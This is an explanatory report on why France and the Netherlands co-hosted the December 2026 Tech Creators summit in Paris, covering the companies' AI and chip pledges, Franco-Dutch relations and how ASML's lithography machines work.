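# Why France and the Netherlands jointly hosted the Tech Creators summit in Paris, December 2026

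## What happened in Paris on 2 December 2026

European political leaders and technology companies met for the Tech Creators summit on 2 December 2026 at the Élysée Palace, the French president's office in Paris. French President Emmanuel Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten chaired it together. Eight companies (Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) pledged joint projects in artificial intelligence (AI) and computer chips, and seven countries launched a shared AI research laboratory.

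Jetten was also in Paris for government consultations, a formal meeting of French and Dutch ministers led by the two countries' leaders. The summit came straight after the consultations, on the same day.

### The day in order

The ministers met first, in the third round of such consultations between the two countries. The Élysée's *Joint declaration* (2026), which both governments issued that afternoon, has eleven chapters covering subjects from Ukraine and the Middle East to organised crime and culture. The Élysée's shorter notice, *Séminaire gouvernemental franco-néerlandais* (2026), lists the subjects as economic security, competitiveness and European sovereignty, and links the talks to Macron's 2 September visit to Eindhoven, in the Dutch chip-making region.

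At a joint press appearance with Macron, Jetten attacked the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would extend American export limits on chip equipment to companies of allied countries, including ASML. He called it "extraordinarily unwise", according to *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a report by the Dutch news agency ANP published in Dagblad010. He said of the summit that the two countries were taking steps that day to strengthen their economic foundations.

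More leaders joined for the summit itself. The Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) mentions heads of state and government and business leaders, but its opening lines do not give a full list. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News, names three leaders besides the hosts: European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Croatian Prime Minister Andrej Plenković. A press photograph from a working session shows chief executives Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, Christophe Fouquet of ASML and Roland Busch of Siemens.

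Von der Leyen argued that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Macron closed the meeting by saying "we can win this race and we want to win this race". The Élysée posted two more texts at about half past seven, and a summit dinner followed at eight.

Hürriyet Daily News dates the announcement to 3 December, but its photo caption dates the working session to Wednesday 2 December. The Élysée and Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) also give 2 December. A separate congress, Adopt AI, opened at the Grand Palais in Paris on 3 December, which may have added to the confusion over the date.

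### The eight companies and how they came together

| Company | Head office | What it makes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airbus | Toulouse, France | Airliners, helicopters, military aircraft, satellites |
| ASML | Veldhoven, Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light |
| BMW | Munich, Germany | Cars and motorcycles |
| Ericsson | Stockholm, Sweden | Mobile network equipment |
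| Mistral AI | Paris, France | AI models and the services to run them |
| Nokia | Espoo, Finland | Mobile, fixed and optical network equipment |
| SAP | Walldorf, Germany | Business software, for example for accounts and stock |
| Siemens | Munich, Germany | Factory automation, industrial software, trains |

Three of the eight companies are based in Germany, more than in either host country, so the number of companies in each country does not explain who chaired the summit.

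The group, now called the Tech Creators Coalition, had existed for some months. In spring 2026 the chief executives of seven of the companies, all but BMW, signed a joint opinion piece, Ericsson's *Europe’s Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*. The Dutch site IO+ covered it on 5 May in *Europe’s tech leaders issue warning* (2026). The executives wrote that Europe was losing competitiveness every day, in a crisis "largely of our own making". They blamed fragmented markets, subsidised foreign rivals and overlapping rules. They wanted simpler digital regulation, looser merger control, public support for flagship projects, and "a dedicated forum where business and political leaders can continuously align".

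To show their weight, the companies cited combined revenue of €417 billion, a market value of almost €1.1 trillion, 957,000 jobs worldwide and more than €40 billion a year in research and development spending. These totals cover the companies' entire business, most of which is aircraft, software, factory equipment and telephone networks, so they reflect the group's political weight far more than how much AI Europe produces.

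The seven had already met von der Leyen in late April. By June they had a permanent dialogue with her, which The Next Web called lobbying in its headline, *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* (2026). Guillaume Faury, the chief executive of Airbus, said that if it was lobbying, it was lobbying "for successful Europe".

Von der Leyen had made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, her unpaid special envoy for industrial AI, and centre-left members of the European Parliament and watchdog groups objected that the Commission was too close to companies it regulates. The Commission saw no conflict of interest. The Next Web also pointed out that, within a week of the April meeting, the EU institutions had begun to move towards a deal that delays obligations for high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, by 16 months. This is weak evidence of influence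 because, as the same article notes, Germany had been pressing for lighter rules on its own account.

BMW joined between June and December. Reports differ on who deserves credit for the summit. ANP calls the coalition an initiative of the eight companies, while Hürriyet Daily News presents the pledges as part of an initiative that Macron and Jetten announced. The two accounts are compatible if the companies formed the group and the governments hosted it. The summit resembles the forum the executives had asked for in the spring, but that alone does not prove the governments were responding to the request.

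### Who issued which text

Several documents came out of the Élysée that day, and they commit different people.

The French and Dutch governments alone issued the joint declaration. It opens with a shared wish to reinforce Europe's "strategic autonomy" and to invest in its technological and industrial future. Three of its eleven chapters directly concern the summit's subject: one on competitiveness and European value chains, one on digital policy, and one on science and talent. The two governments also issued a separate statement on nuclear deterrence, which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua covered in *France, Netherlands agree on bilateral cooperation framework for nuclear deterrence* (2026). That statement shows that the summit was part of a wider rapprochement, though it is unrelated to AI.

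The summit's political text is the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), or the Paris industrial call for short. It sets out a shared ambition, then the industrial projects, the conditions for success and a joint call for action, linking what the companies plan to do with what they and the governments want from European policy.

Readers can easily mistake the December text for the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published three weeks earlier, on 9 November. The earlier call deals with the dangers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. Its supporters pledged to build a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks. According to a November 2026 report in The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed it, including the American developers OpenAI and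 Anthropic. The December text is about European industry catching up with such companies.

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission back the research laboratory, which is called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Its founders describe it in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) as pooling public computing capacity and private investment. Hürriyet Daily News lists the same seven countries as partners in a venture to foster start-ups, which is probably a loose description of EFAI.

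The projects are the companies' own commitments. The eight companies put forward joint plans for computing capacity, chip design, aircraft and cars. A further 80 companies presented around 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. The most quoted number of the day, up to €150 billion a year, is the French presidency's estimate of how much the eight companies' projects could add to Europe's annual economic output by 2030–2035, not a sum anyone has pledged to spend.

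### What an AI model needs

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers that developers adjust, by training on text, images or other data, until the models give useful answers. Training and running a model both take an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, mostly graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. A large developer needs tens of thousands of these chips or more, in data centres with their own power supply and cooling. Computing capacity is the amount of this hardware that a company or country can use.

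Developers must pay for all of this well before the model brings in any revenue. Without investors, even a developer with good scientists cannot rent or build enough data centres to compete, which is why the summit's texts mention capital alongside chips and research.

Companies that design AI chips mostly rely on foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, the American company that designs the best-known AI chips, has its chips made this way. The most important foundry for advanced chips is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, its only supplier for the finest patterns. A European AI company may therefore run its models on chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese company made with a Dutch machine.

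The Élysée describes the eight Tech Creators as covering the whole value chain in a range of sectors, including AI. That overstates their coverage of AI, because none of the eight is a foundry or designs chips that compete with Nvidia's for training large models. The group does have one indispensable link in the chain, ASML, and is also strong at the far end, where carmakers, aircraft builders and factories use AI.

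In their opinion piece, the chief executives used the phrase "technological sovereignty", which means the ability to obtain and use key technology without a foreign government or company being able to cut it off. A country can have this without making everything at home. It could buy all its chips abroad and still be fairly safe if it had several suppliers, or if the suppliers depended on it for something in return.

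On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to the American legal publication Lawfare. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how AI sovereignty dominated the talk around a G7 summit and a Paris technology fair days after the restriction. The interruption was short, but it made the risk of losing access concrete for any European business that had built its work on those models.

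### Who decides in Europe

No single European authority could deliver what the summit promised. The European Commission, in Brussels, proposes EU laws, but the European Parliament and the member states' ministers must pass them. The Commission also reviews large mergers, conducts trade policy and checks that national subsidies do not distort competition. Its budget is small, at roughly one per cent of the EU's economic output.

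National governments have most of the public money, control defence and energy policy, and issue export licences for sensitive goods. The Dutch government, for example, decides whether ASML may ship a given machine abroad. A company that wants subsidies for a chip design centre needs a national treasury to pay and the Commission to approve. If it also wants easier merger rules, it has to persuade Brussels. It therefore made sense for von der Leyen to attend alongside national leaders.

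Joint projects often combine national and EU action. In *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, Krempl reported in September 2026 that 19 EU countries had started a joint industrial AI project of more than ten billion euros. They are using the procedure for "important projects of common European interest", which lets several governments subsidise an industry together with the Commission's consent. The EU also has a programme for computing capacity, and in July it opened a call for seven very large AI data centres, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

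### Where Europe stood in AI

Few people at the summit would have denied that Europe was behind. Euronews' *French President Macron and Dutch PM Jetten host Tech Creators summit* (2026) introduced the event by placing Europe after both China and the United States. Fouquet, who sells machines to the chip industry, had called Europe "quite behind" earlier in the year. He pointed out that the United States buys 80 per cent of the world's most advanced chips.

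Money is part of the explanation. In May 2026 the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, wrote that Europe had no equivalents of the American technology giants and no deep pool of private finance to grow them (CER, 2026). It also warned against writing the sector off, and its examples of success included four of the eight companies at the Élysée: ASML, SAP, Nokia and Ericsson. Mistral AI is the only one of the eight whose main business is general-purpose AI models.

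At the Paris meetings, European leaders answered this weakness by presenting the continent's industrial base as its main advantage, as González (2026) reported for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE in *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial*. The large companies asked for faster procedures and more money for infrastructure. Von der Leyen had taken the same line as the leaders in her State of the Union speech in September, when she said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology itself to draw the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, called that a major shift from 2025, when European AI had still been "essential to Europe's future independence".

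The summit did not settle whether Europe should put AI to work in its existing industries or try again to build the leading models itself. Three months after the speech, Europe was pursuing both. Macron spoke of winning the race, and the Commission endorsed a laboratory that, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, is to work on frontier models.

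## How Macron and Jetten came to host together

France and the Netherlands held their first formal government consultations in 2022, four years before the summit. The summit grew out of Macron's visit to ASML in September 2026. The documents describe these steps in some detail but contain little about why the two leaders decided to co-chair the summit, so any account of their motives is partly inference.

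### Three rounds of consultations in five years

*Joint statement by President Emmanuel Macron and the Prime Minister* (Macron and Rutte, 2021) announced a plan for regular meetings between the French president and the Dutch prime minister, then Mark Rutte, without fixing how often they would take place. Ministers for defence, justice, the economy, migration, innovation and energy would join them. On economic policy, the two leaders agreed as a compromise that the EU should gain strategic autonomy "while preserving an open economy" and avoiding protectionism. The commitment to openness mattered to the Dutch, whose economy depends heavily on trade.

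The first round took place on 9 March 2022. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Joint Communiqué on the implementation of the Joint Declaration* (2022), the two sides announced work on an innovation pact, backed by their main employers' organisations, France's MEDEF and the Netherlands' VNO-NCW. They signed the pact at the second round, in Amsterdam on 12 April 2023, during Macron's state visit. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Joint declaration government consultations Netherlands France 12 April 2023* (2023), the pact would help the two countries cooperate on semiconductors, quantum technology, cleaner industry, food and transport. The declaration did not mention artificial intelligence.

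More than three and a half years passed before the third round, although VNO-NCW's *The Dutch-French Innovation Pact* calls the consultations "annual". Domestic politics is the most likely reason for the gap. Rutte's government fell in July 2023, and the next Dutch coalition included Geert Wilders's anti-EU Party for Freedom and lasted less than a year. In France, Macron dissolved parliament in June 2024 and then went through several prime ministers.

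### Jetten takes office

Jetten leads Democrats 66 (D66), a liberal party that favours closer European integration. He became prime minister in late February 2026 after 117 days of negotiations (Sénat, *La coopération franco-néerlandaise au prisme de l’autonomie stratégique*, 2026). His coalition with the liberal-conservative VVD and the Christian Democrats has 66 of the 150 seats in the lower house, so it needs opposition votes to pass legislation.

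The coalition partners had already set out a more European course. Table.Media's *New government coalition in The Hague* (2026) reported at the start of February that they wanted joint European defence structures and a European authority to enforce sanctions. The new foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, met his French counterpart in Paris on 5 March, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Netherlands* (2026), only days after the government took office.

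Ministers took up the economic side in early summer, when Sébastien Martin, the French industry minister, visited the Netherlands at the invitation of Heleen Herbert, the Dutch economy minister. Holland High Tech's *The Netherlands and France are strengthening their ties* (2026) mentions high-risk strategic dependencies as a key theme of their talks. In April 2026, Netherlands and You's *Franco-Dutch Pact for Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026), on a Dutch government website, had already described the 2023 pact in more political terms, as a contribution to the EU's "strategic and technological autonomy".

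### The visit to ASML on 2 September 2026

Macron travelled to Eindhoven on 2 September and visited ASML's headquarters with a delegation of French companies, including Mistral AI. According to the Élysée's *Déplacement au Royaume des Pays-Bas* (2026), he also talked with heads of European technology companies, notably those in the Tech Creators initiative. They discussed how to support innovation, reduce critical dependencies and introduce a European preference, meaning rules that favour European suppliers in public purchasing or subsidies. The Hague Insider's *Jetten and Macron at ASML* (2026) reported that both leaders urged Europe to build its own technology champions faster and linked technological leadership to military power as well as prosperity.

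The two governments issued a joint statement that day, which the Élysée posted as "Dialogue franco-néerlandais sur la tech". It did not announce the summit. The English text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026), gives no date or place for a further meeting and does not mention the coming consultations. It comes closest when it calls the day's talks "a next step towards a broader European effort".

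Even so, the statement already contained most of the plan for December. France and the Netherlands wanted to extend their cooperation to the European level with the Commission, other member states and the Tech Creators Coalition, which they mentioned by name. Industry would "take the lead" in finding projects, and governments would remove obstacles. The results were to be "bankable projects" and "investment commitments". Companies and governments divided the work in much the same way at the Élysée three months later.

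The statement also shows how far the two countries had moved since 2021. The phrase about an open economy is gone, and the governments instead support "targeted and proportionate European content criteria" in public purchasing and public aid for the digital sector. France had wanted similar criteria for years. The words "targeted and proportionate" look like a Dutch safeguard against broader criteria, although the text does not show who asked for them.

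The two governments said they wanted to "double down" on European action to develop frontier AI models and secure access to them. They intended to raise this with Snabe, the Commission's special envoy, and at a special European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet.

That informal meeting of EU leaders took place in Dublin in November, and Macron used it to announce the summit. On 13 November he wrote on X that France and the Netherlands would bring governments and AI companies to "the same table" in Paris on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *La France et les Pays-Bas organiseront une réunion sur l'indépendance européenne* (2026). His message was mostly about companies like Mistral, which he named. He argued that a European company developing a leading model should be able to find the computing power to train it, the capital to grow, customers to use it and its first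 large contracts in Europe. The public had less than three weeks' notice, but the organisers had probably been working since September, because joint projects among eight large companies take longer than three weeks to prepare.

### The nuclear agreement of the same day

The rapprochement went beyond technology. On 2 December Macron and Jetten agreed on a framework for cooperation on "forward deterrence", France's policy of involving other European countries more closely in its nuclear deterrence. The Élysée published the *Déclaration conjointe sur le renforcement de la coopération* (2026) at one in the afternoon, half an hour after the consultations were due to start, so officials must have settled the text beforehand.

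Macron had launched the policy in a speech on 2 March, in which he also said that France would expand its arsenal. An internal Dutch government note shows that ministers had approved the cooperation before the speech but could inform parliament only afterwards. The defence and foreign ministers, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Berendsen (2026), wrote to parliament later that day in *Internationale militaire samenwerking* that the decision was in line with the coalition agreement. They argued that the plan did not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because France would still own its weapons. They declined to give details.

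Parliament offered little opposition, and DutchNews' *Coalition parties “open to talks” on French nuclear weapons* (2026) described the response as broadly positive. A joint steering group first met in the autumn, as The Hague Insider's *First meeting of new Nuclear Steering Group between France and the Netherlands* (2026) reported in mid-October.

The December framework is modest in practice. According to Xinhua's *La France et les Pays-Bas annoncent le renforcement de leur coopération* (2026), which gives the fullest account, the two countries will hold a "structured dialogue" and look for ways their armed forces can work together. France keeps independent control of its nuclear weapons. The cooperation is meant to complement NATO's nuclear mission, to which the Netherlands contributes aircraft that can carry American nuclear weapons in a conflict. The governments also say European security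 rests on the American nuclear guarantee as well as on French and British forces.

The Netherlands was one of eight countries that joined Macron's initiative at the start, Xinhua reported, along with Germany, Britain, Poland, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. France also issued a similar joint statement with Denmark on 3 December, according to the Élysée's news listings, so the Dutch were not getting special treatment. Still, the agreement with the Netherlands shows that the two governments had come to trust each other on matters far more sensitive than industrial policy. They had already connected the subjects in September, in a technology statement that begins by linking technological leadership to "economic power, political influence and military capability".

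### Possible reasons for the pairing

The simplest explanation is that Jetten and several of his ministers were already coming to Paris for consultations, the previous round having been in Amsterdam, and it was natural to add a larger meeting in the evening. The documents support part of this. The Élysée presents the consultations as a continuation of the Eindhoven visit and the 2023 round, and the summit followed them directly.

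But the consultations had no fixed timetable, so the two governments could choose the date and may have chosen it to suit the summit. Consultations also do not normally include an event of this kind. The 2022 communiqué and the 2023 declaration do not mention any comparable gathering of other leaders and company heads. The calendar is a good explanation for the summit's date and place, but a weaker one for the decision to hold a summit at all.

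A more substantial reason is that ASML is Dutch and Mistral, in which it owns shares, is French. Macron took Mistral to ASML's headquarters in September, and the joint statement that day cited Europe's "global advantage" in lithography machines. If the aim was to show that Europe had companies at both ends of the AI supply chain, France and the Netherlands were the obvious hosts.

The companies have been more cautious about the symbolism. When ASML invested in Mistral in 2025, its chief executive, Fouquet, told the Financial Times that ASML had not chosen Mistral for being European. He called any gain for European sovereignty an "additional benefit". Van Gerven (2025), in *The Mistral deal*, an editorial in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, doubted that business and geopolitics could be separated so neatly. However, Fouquet's remark is evidence about why ASML bought the shares, and governments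 can make political use of a deal struck for commercial reasons. The link between the two companies and both leaders' attention to it are documented, but the claim that this link decided who hosted is a strong inference.

Business ties between the countries also extend beyond two companies. MKB-Nederland (2026), which represents smaller Dutch firms, noted that Dutch participants had attended the Adopt AI congress in Paris for five years in a row, including six start-ups in 2025. Such contacts made cooperation easier, but France has many with other neighbours as well.

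In the spring, seven of the eight Tech Creators companies had called for something like the summit, a regular forum with political leaders. Fouquet, Faury and colleagues offered to "support those European leaders willing to take bold action" in the copy of that appeal on ASML's website, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet co-signed opinion piece with European technology companies*. Macron met Tech Creators companies in Eindhoven, and the two governments then adopted the coalition as a partner in their joint statement.

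The appeal did not single out France or the Netherlands, though. The coalition already had a standing dialogue with von der Leyen, so Brussels would have been at least as natural a venue. The companies' wishes help to explain the meeting's format and its emphasis on joint projects, but they explain the choice of hosts only if Macron and Jetten were the first leaders to take up the offer. This is possible, but the sequence of events is the only evidence for it.

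American pressure gave both governments a reason to look for allies. The Dutch wanted support against the MATCH Act, which Jetten attacked beside Macron on the day of the summit. Macron had argued for years that Europe should depend less on the United States, and the temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June had given him a new example. The September statement includes two warnings about extraterritorial laws (foreign laws that apply to conduct or companies in Europe), once on sensitive data in the cloud and once on quantum technology.

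Both countries could gain from working together. The Netherlands is a medium-sized country with one extremely important company, and it can resist Washington more easily with a large member state beside it. France had pushed for a European preference while more trade-minded governments hesitated, and Dutch support makes the idea harder to dismiss as French protectionism.

This exchange is an inference, however, and neither government has described the partnership as a bargain. The September statement does not mention the United States. The nuclear agreement reaffirms the role of American nuclear weapons in Europe, which is evidence against seeing the day as a break with Washington. Both governments appear to want more protection from American decisions while keeping the alliance. The Dutch have particular reason to be careful because their air force takes part in NATO's nuclear mission.

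The evidence is weakest for domestic motives. Macron's second term ends in May 2027, and the constitution bars him from a third consecutive term. He has had no majority in parliament since 2022, and the 2024 election weakened his position further. European policy is one of the few areas where a French president can act without a parliamentary majority, and a summit with prominent companies gives him a concrete result to point to from his long campaign for European sovereignty.

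Jetten, by contrast, leads a minority government that has to negotiate over every budget, whereas co-chairing a meeting in Paris takes few resources and needs no vote. Standing up for ASML, the country's most valuable company, is also popular well beyond his party. French senators visiting the Netherlands and the Dutch politicians they met both remarked on the fragmentation of their countries' lower houses, according to the Sénat report. Both leaders therefore had reasons to prefer working at the European level, but much the same was true of almost any European leader in late 2026, and neither man's statements about the summit refer to his position at home.

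### Germany's part

Germany, home to three of the eight companies, is France's usual partner for an initiative like this. The two countries had hosted one together the year before, when Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, led a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025.

The Berlin and Paris summits both brought together ministers and company heads to announce commitments. The organisers in Berlin counted more than €12 billion in planned investment by companies. SAP and Mistral, which both later joined the coalition, announced joint work there on AI for public administration. But the Berlin agenda focused more on cloud services, data, government software and lighter digital rules, including a delay to parts of the AI Act. Paris gave much more attention to chips and manufacturing, which suited a Dutch co-host. The Berlin summit also produced a Franco-German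 task force, whereas the Paris summit started from a group that the companies had formed themselves.

Germany and France kept working together after Berlin. In June 2026 they published the *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), an attempt to turn the idea into criteria that companies and public bodies can use to check their own weak points. The 26th Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) met near Cologne on 17 July and agreed on new initiatives for competitiveness and sovereignty. By then, France and the Netherlands had held only two rounds of consultations.

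France's military cooperation had also gone further with Germany than with the Netherlands. France and Germany announced a nuclear steering group in March, according to *Paris and Berlin sharpen Europe’s deterrence* (2026). By July, two French Rafale fighters and two German Eurofighters had practised air-to-air refuelling together, as *Germany and France launch nuclear cooperation* (2026) reported. France's steering group with the Netherlands had not yet met.

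Germany, like the Netherlands, had moved closer to Macron's position even on European preference. Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference* reported in 2025 that Macron had praised French and German convergence on the subject, while Merz stressed simpler rules and less paperwork for business. The Paris summit was therefore not a sign that France had replaced Germany with the Netherlands as a partner.

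Germany took part in the Paris summit but did not host it. Its government backs the new research laboratory, and the head of Siemens joined a working session. Hürriyet Daily News did not list Merz among the leaders at the summit, but its list was incomplete, so he may have attended.

A three-way invitation with Germany would have had precedents. France, Germany and the Netherlands issued a joint statement on quantum technology in 2022. In the first half of 2025, the heads of their government digital services signed a declaration of intent on digital sovereignty, which, according to numerique.gouv.fr, they hoped to open to other EU countries. One plausible reason Germany did not co-host is that it had already hosted in Berlin. Another is that a summit led by France and the Netherlands looks less like the two largest member states deciding for everyone else, which could help when the Commission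 and smaller countries have to approve what the companies want.

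## What the Netherlands contributes to making AI chips

Dutch companies build machines that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States use to produce the processors that train large AI models. The Netherlands does not design or manufacture these processors itself, but one Dutch company, ASML, is the world's only supplier of the most advanced type of machine. Few other countries could bring anything comparable to a summit on AI. It is less clear how much bargaining power this gives Europe, because ASML relies on German and American technology and sells almost nothing in Europe.

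### From design to finished processor

Making an AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, depends on dozens of companies. The table lists the main steps and the Dutch role in each.

| Step | Leading companies | Dutch part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom (US) | Small start-ups only |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | None |
| Blank silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco (Japan) | None |
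| Depositing thin layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | ASM International, for the thinnest layers |
| Printing the pattern (lithography) | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) for older types | ASML |
| Etching the pattern | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | None |
| Measuring and inspecting | KLA (US) | ASML, as a smaller supplier |
| Running the factory | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | None |
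| Making the memory chips | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | None |
| Joining chips in a package | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan) | BESI, which makes the machines |

Siemens, one of the eight Tech Creators companies, appears near the top because it bought Mentor Graphics, an American maker of chip design software, in 2017.

Most of the manufacturing time goes into building up the chip layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, describes how a factory makes a single layer. The factory deposits a film of material and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive substance. The lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist. The factory then bakes and develops the wafer to fix the pattern, and etches away the excess material with reactive gases. Sometimes it also bombards the silicon with ions to adjust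 its electrical properties. Finally, it removes the remaining photoresist and starts the next layer. A finished chip takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

Lithography is the only one of these steps that treats each chip on the wafer individually. This lets manufacturers correct small errors chip by chip, which raises the number of chips that work.

ASM International, from Almere near Amsterdam, makes deposition machines. It founded ASML in 1984 with the electronics group Philips, but ASM and ASML are now separate companies. ASM specialises in atomic layer deposition. The machine lets in a gas that reacts with the surface until a single layer of molecules covers it, and then the reaction stops by itself. The machine flushes out the gas and lets in a second one, which reacts with the layer left by the first. Repeating this cycle produces a very uniform film, even inside narrow gaps.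 The newest processors need more of these films because the gate that switches each transistor on and off now wraps around thin sheets of silicon. ASM leads the market for this technique, but does much of its manufacturing in Singapore and South Korea.

BESI, based in Duiven near Arnhem, makes machines for packaging chips, the last stage of production. A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, and the largest AI chips already fill most of that. Designers therefore put several pieces of silicon in one package, along with stacks of memory. BESI is the leading maker of machines for hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two chips directly, without solder. The contacts can then sit much closer together, so data moves between the chips faster and with less energy. AMD already uses hybrid bonding in its AI accelerators, but much of the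 industry still uses solder, so chipmakers can do without BESI more easily than without ASML. BESI also has a large American shareholder, Applied Materials, which bought 9 per cent of the company in 2025.

NXP, based in Eindhoven, is the largest Dutch company that makes chips itself, but it has little to do with training AI models. It was once the chip division of Philips and now sells processors, radar chips and security chips for cars, factories and payment cards. Some of these can run small AI models inside a vehicle or a machine, and in 2025 NXP bought Kinara, a Californian company that designs processors for this purpose. NXP is therefore more relevant to the summit's plans for AI in industry than to the development of the largest models.

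### How an EUV machine works

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about forty times shorter than that of green light. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) No ordinary lamp or laser produces enough of this light for a factory, so ASML's machines make it from tin:

1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each thinner than a human hair, through a vacuum chamber at a rate of about 50,000 per second.
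2. A powerful laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it into a disc, and the second vaporises it.
3. The tin turns into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. At more than 200,000 degrees Celsius, this plasma gives off EUV light.
4. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it on to further mirrors, which shape the beam. Lenses would not work, because glass absorbs EUV light. Air does too, which is why the whole path lies in a vacuum.
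5. The beam reflects off the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip at several times its final size.
6. More mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in step while the beam sweeps across, and then the machine shifts the wafer and prints the next chip.

The mirrors consist of many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, but each one reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After ten mirrors, less than 3 per cent is left. The light source therefore has to be very powerful, and its power largely determines how many wafers a factory can process in an hour. ASML's current standard model, the NXE:3800E, handles 220 wafers an hour, 37 per cent more than its predecessor. In April 2025 the company demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, which should eventually allow higher speeds.

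Even advanced chips need EUV only for their finest layers. According to ASML, machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more, still print most layers. The best of these are immersion machines, which keep a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer.

### How small a machine can print

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion, a formula from optics:

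smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. A wider cone gives a sharper image. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the quality of the photoresist, the angle of the light and small corrections to the mask. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a realistic value for a well-run factory. With k1 at 0.3, the three main types of machine compare as follows:

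| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 43 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.55 ≈ 7 nm |

"Feature" here means the width of one line in a dense row of lines separated by gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every two features.

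EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light in an immersion machine, but EUV machines print features only three and a half times smaller because their numerical aperture is lower. Numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air or a vacuum, but the water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. EUV machines have to use mirrors in a vacuum, and their first commercial generation reached only 0.33.

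The high-aperture machines, which ASML sells as High NA, recover some of that loss. In principle they fit nearly three times as many features into the same area as standard EUV. But their optics print only half the usual area in one exposure, which is a drawback for AI chips in particular. To make a very large accelerator with them, a manufacturer has to split the design into smaller chips or join two exposures precisely.

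Immersion machines can also get below 43 nanometres. The factory splits a dense pattern into two or more exposures, each with lines far enough apart to print, which interlock on the wafer. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, without EUV. But every additional exposure requires another mask and more processing steps, each of which can introduce misalignment. EUV replaces several exposures with one. Its advantage is therefore partly lower cost and a larger share of working chips, and the limit on what chipmakers can do without it is less sharp than the formula suggests.

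Chipmakers use names such as "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre" as commercial labels for generations of manufacturing technology, so making a 2-nanometre chip does not require a machine that prints 2-nanometre lines. Until the 1990s the number roughly matched a real dimension of the transistor. On a 3-nanometre chip today, the gates of neighbouring transistors are nearly 50 nanometres apart. The finest wires repeat about every 23 nanometres, so each wire is about 12 nanometres wide, close to the limit of standard EUV in the table.

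### ASML's business in 2026

Demand for AI chips has made 2026 by far the best year in ASML's history. In April, ASML (2026) expected sales of €36–40 billion for the year, up from €32.7 billion in 2025. By October, it had raised its forecast to €44–45 billion, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Sales | Net profit |
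| --- | --- | --- |
| First | €8.8 billion | €2.8 billion |
| Second | €9.3 billion | €2.9 billion |
| Third | €11.7 billion | €5.0 billion |
| Fourth (company forecast) | €14.2–15.2 billion | no forecast |

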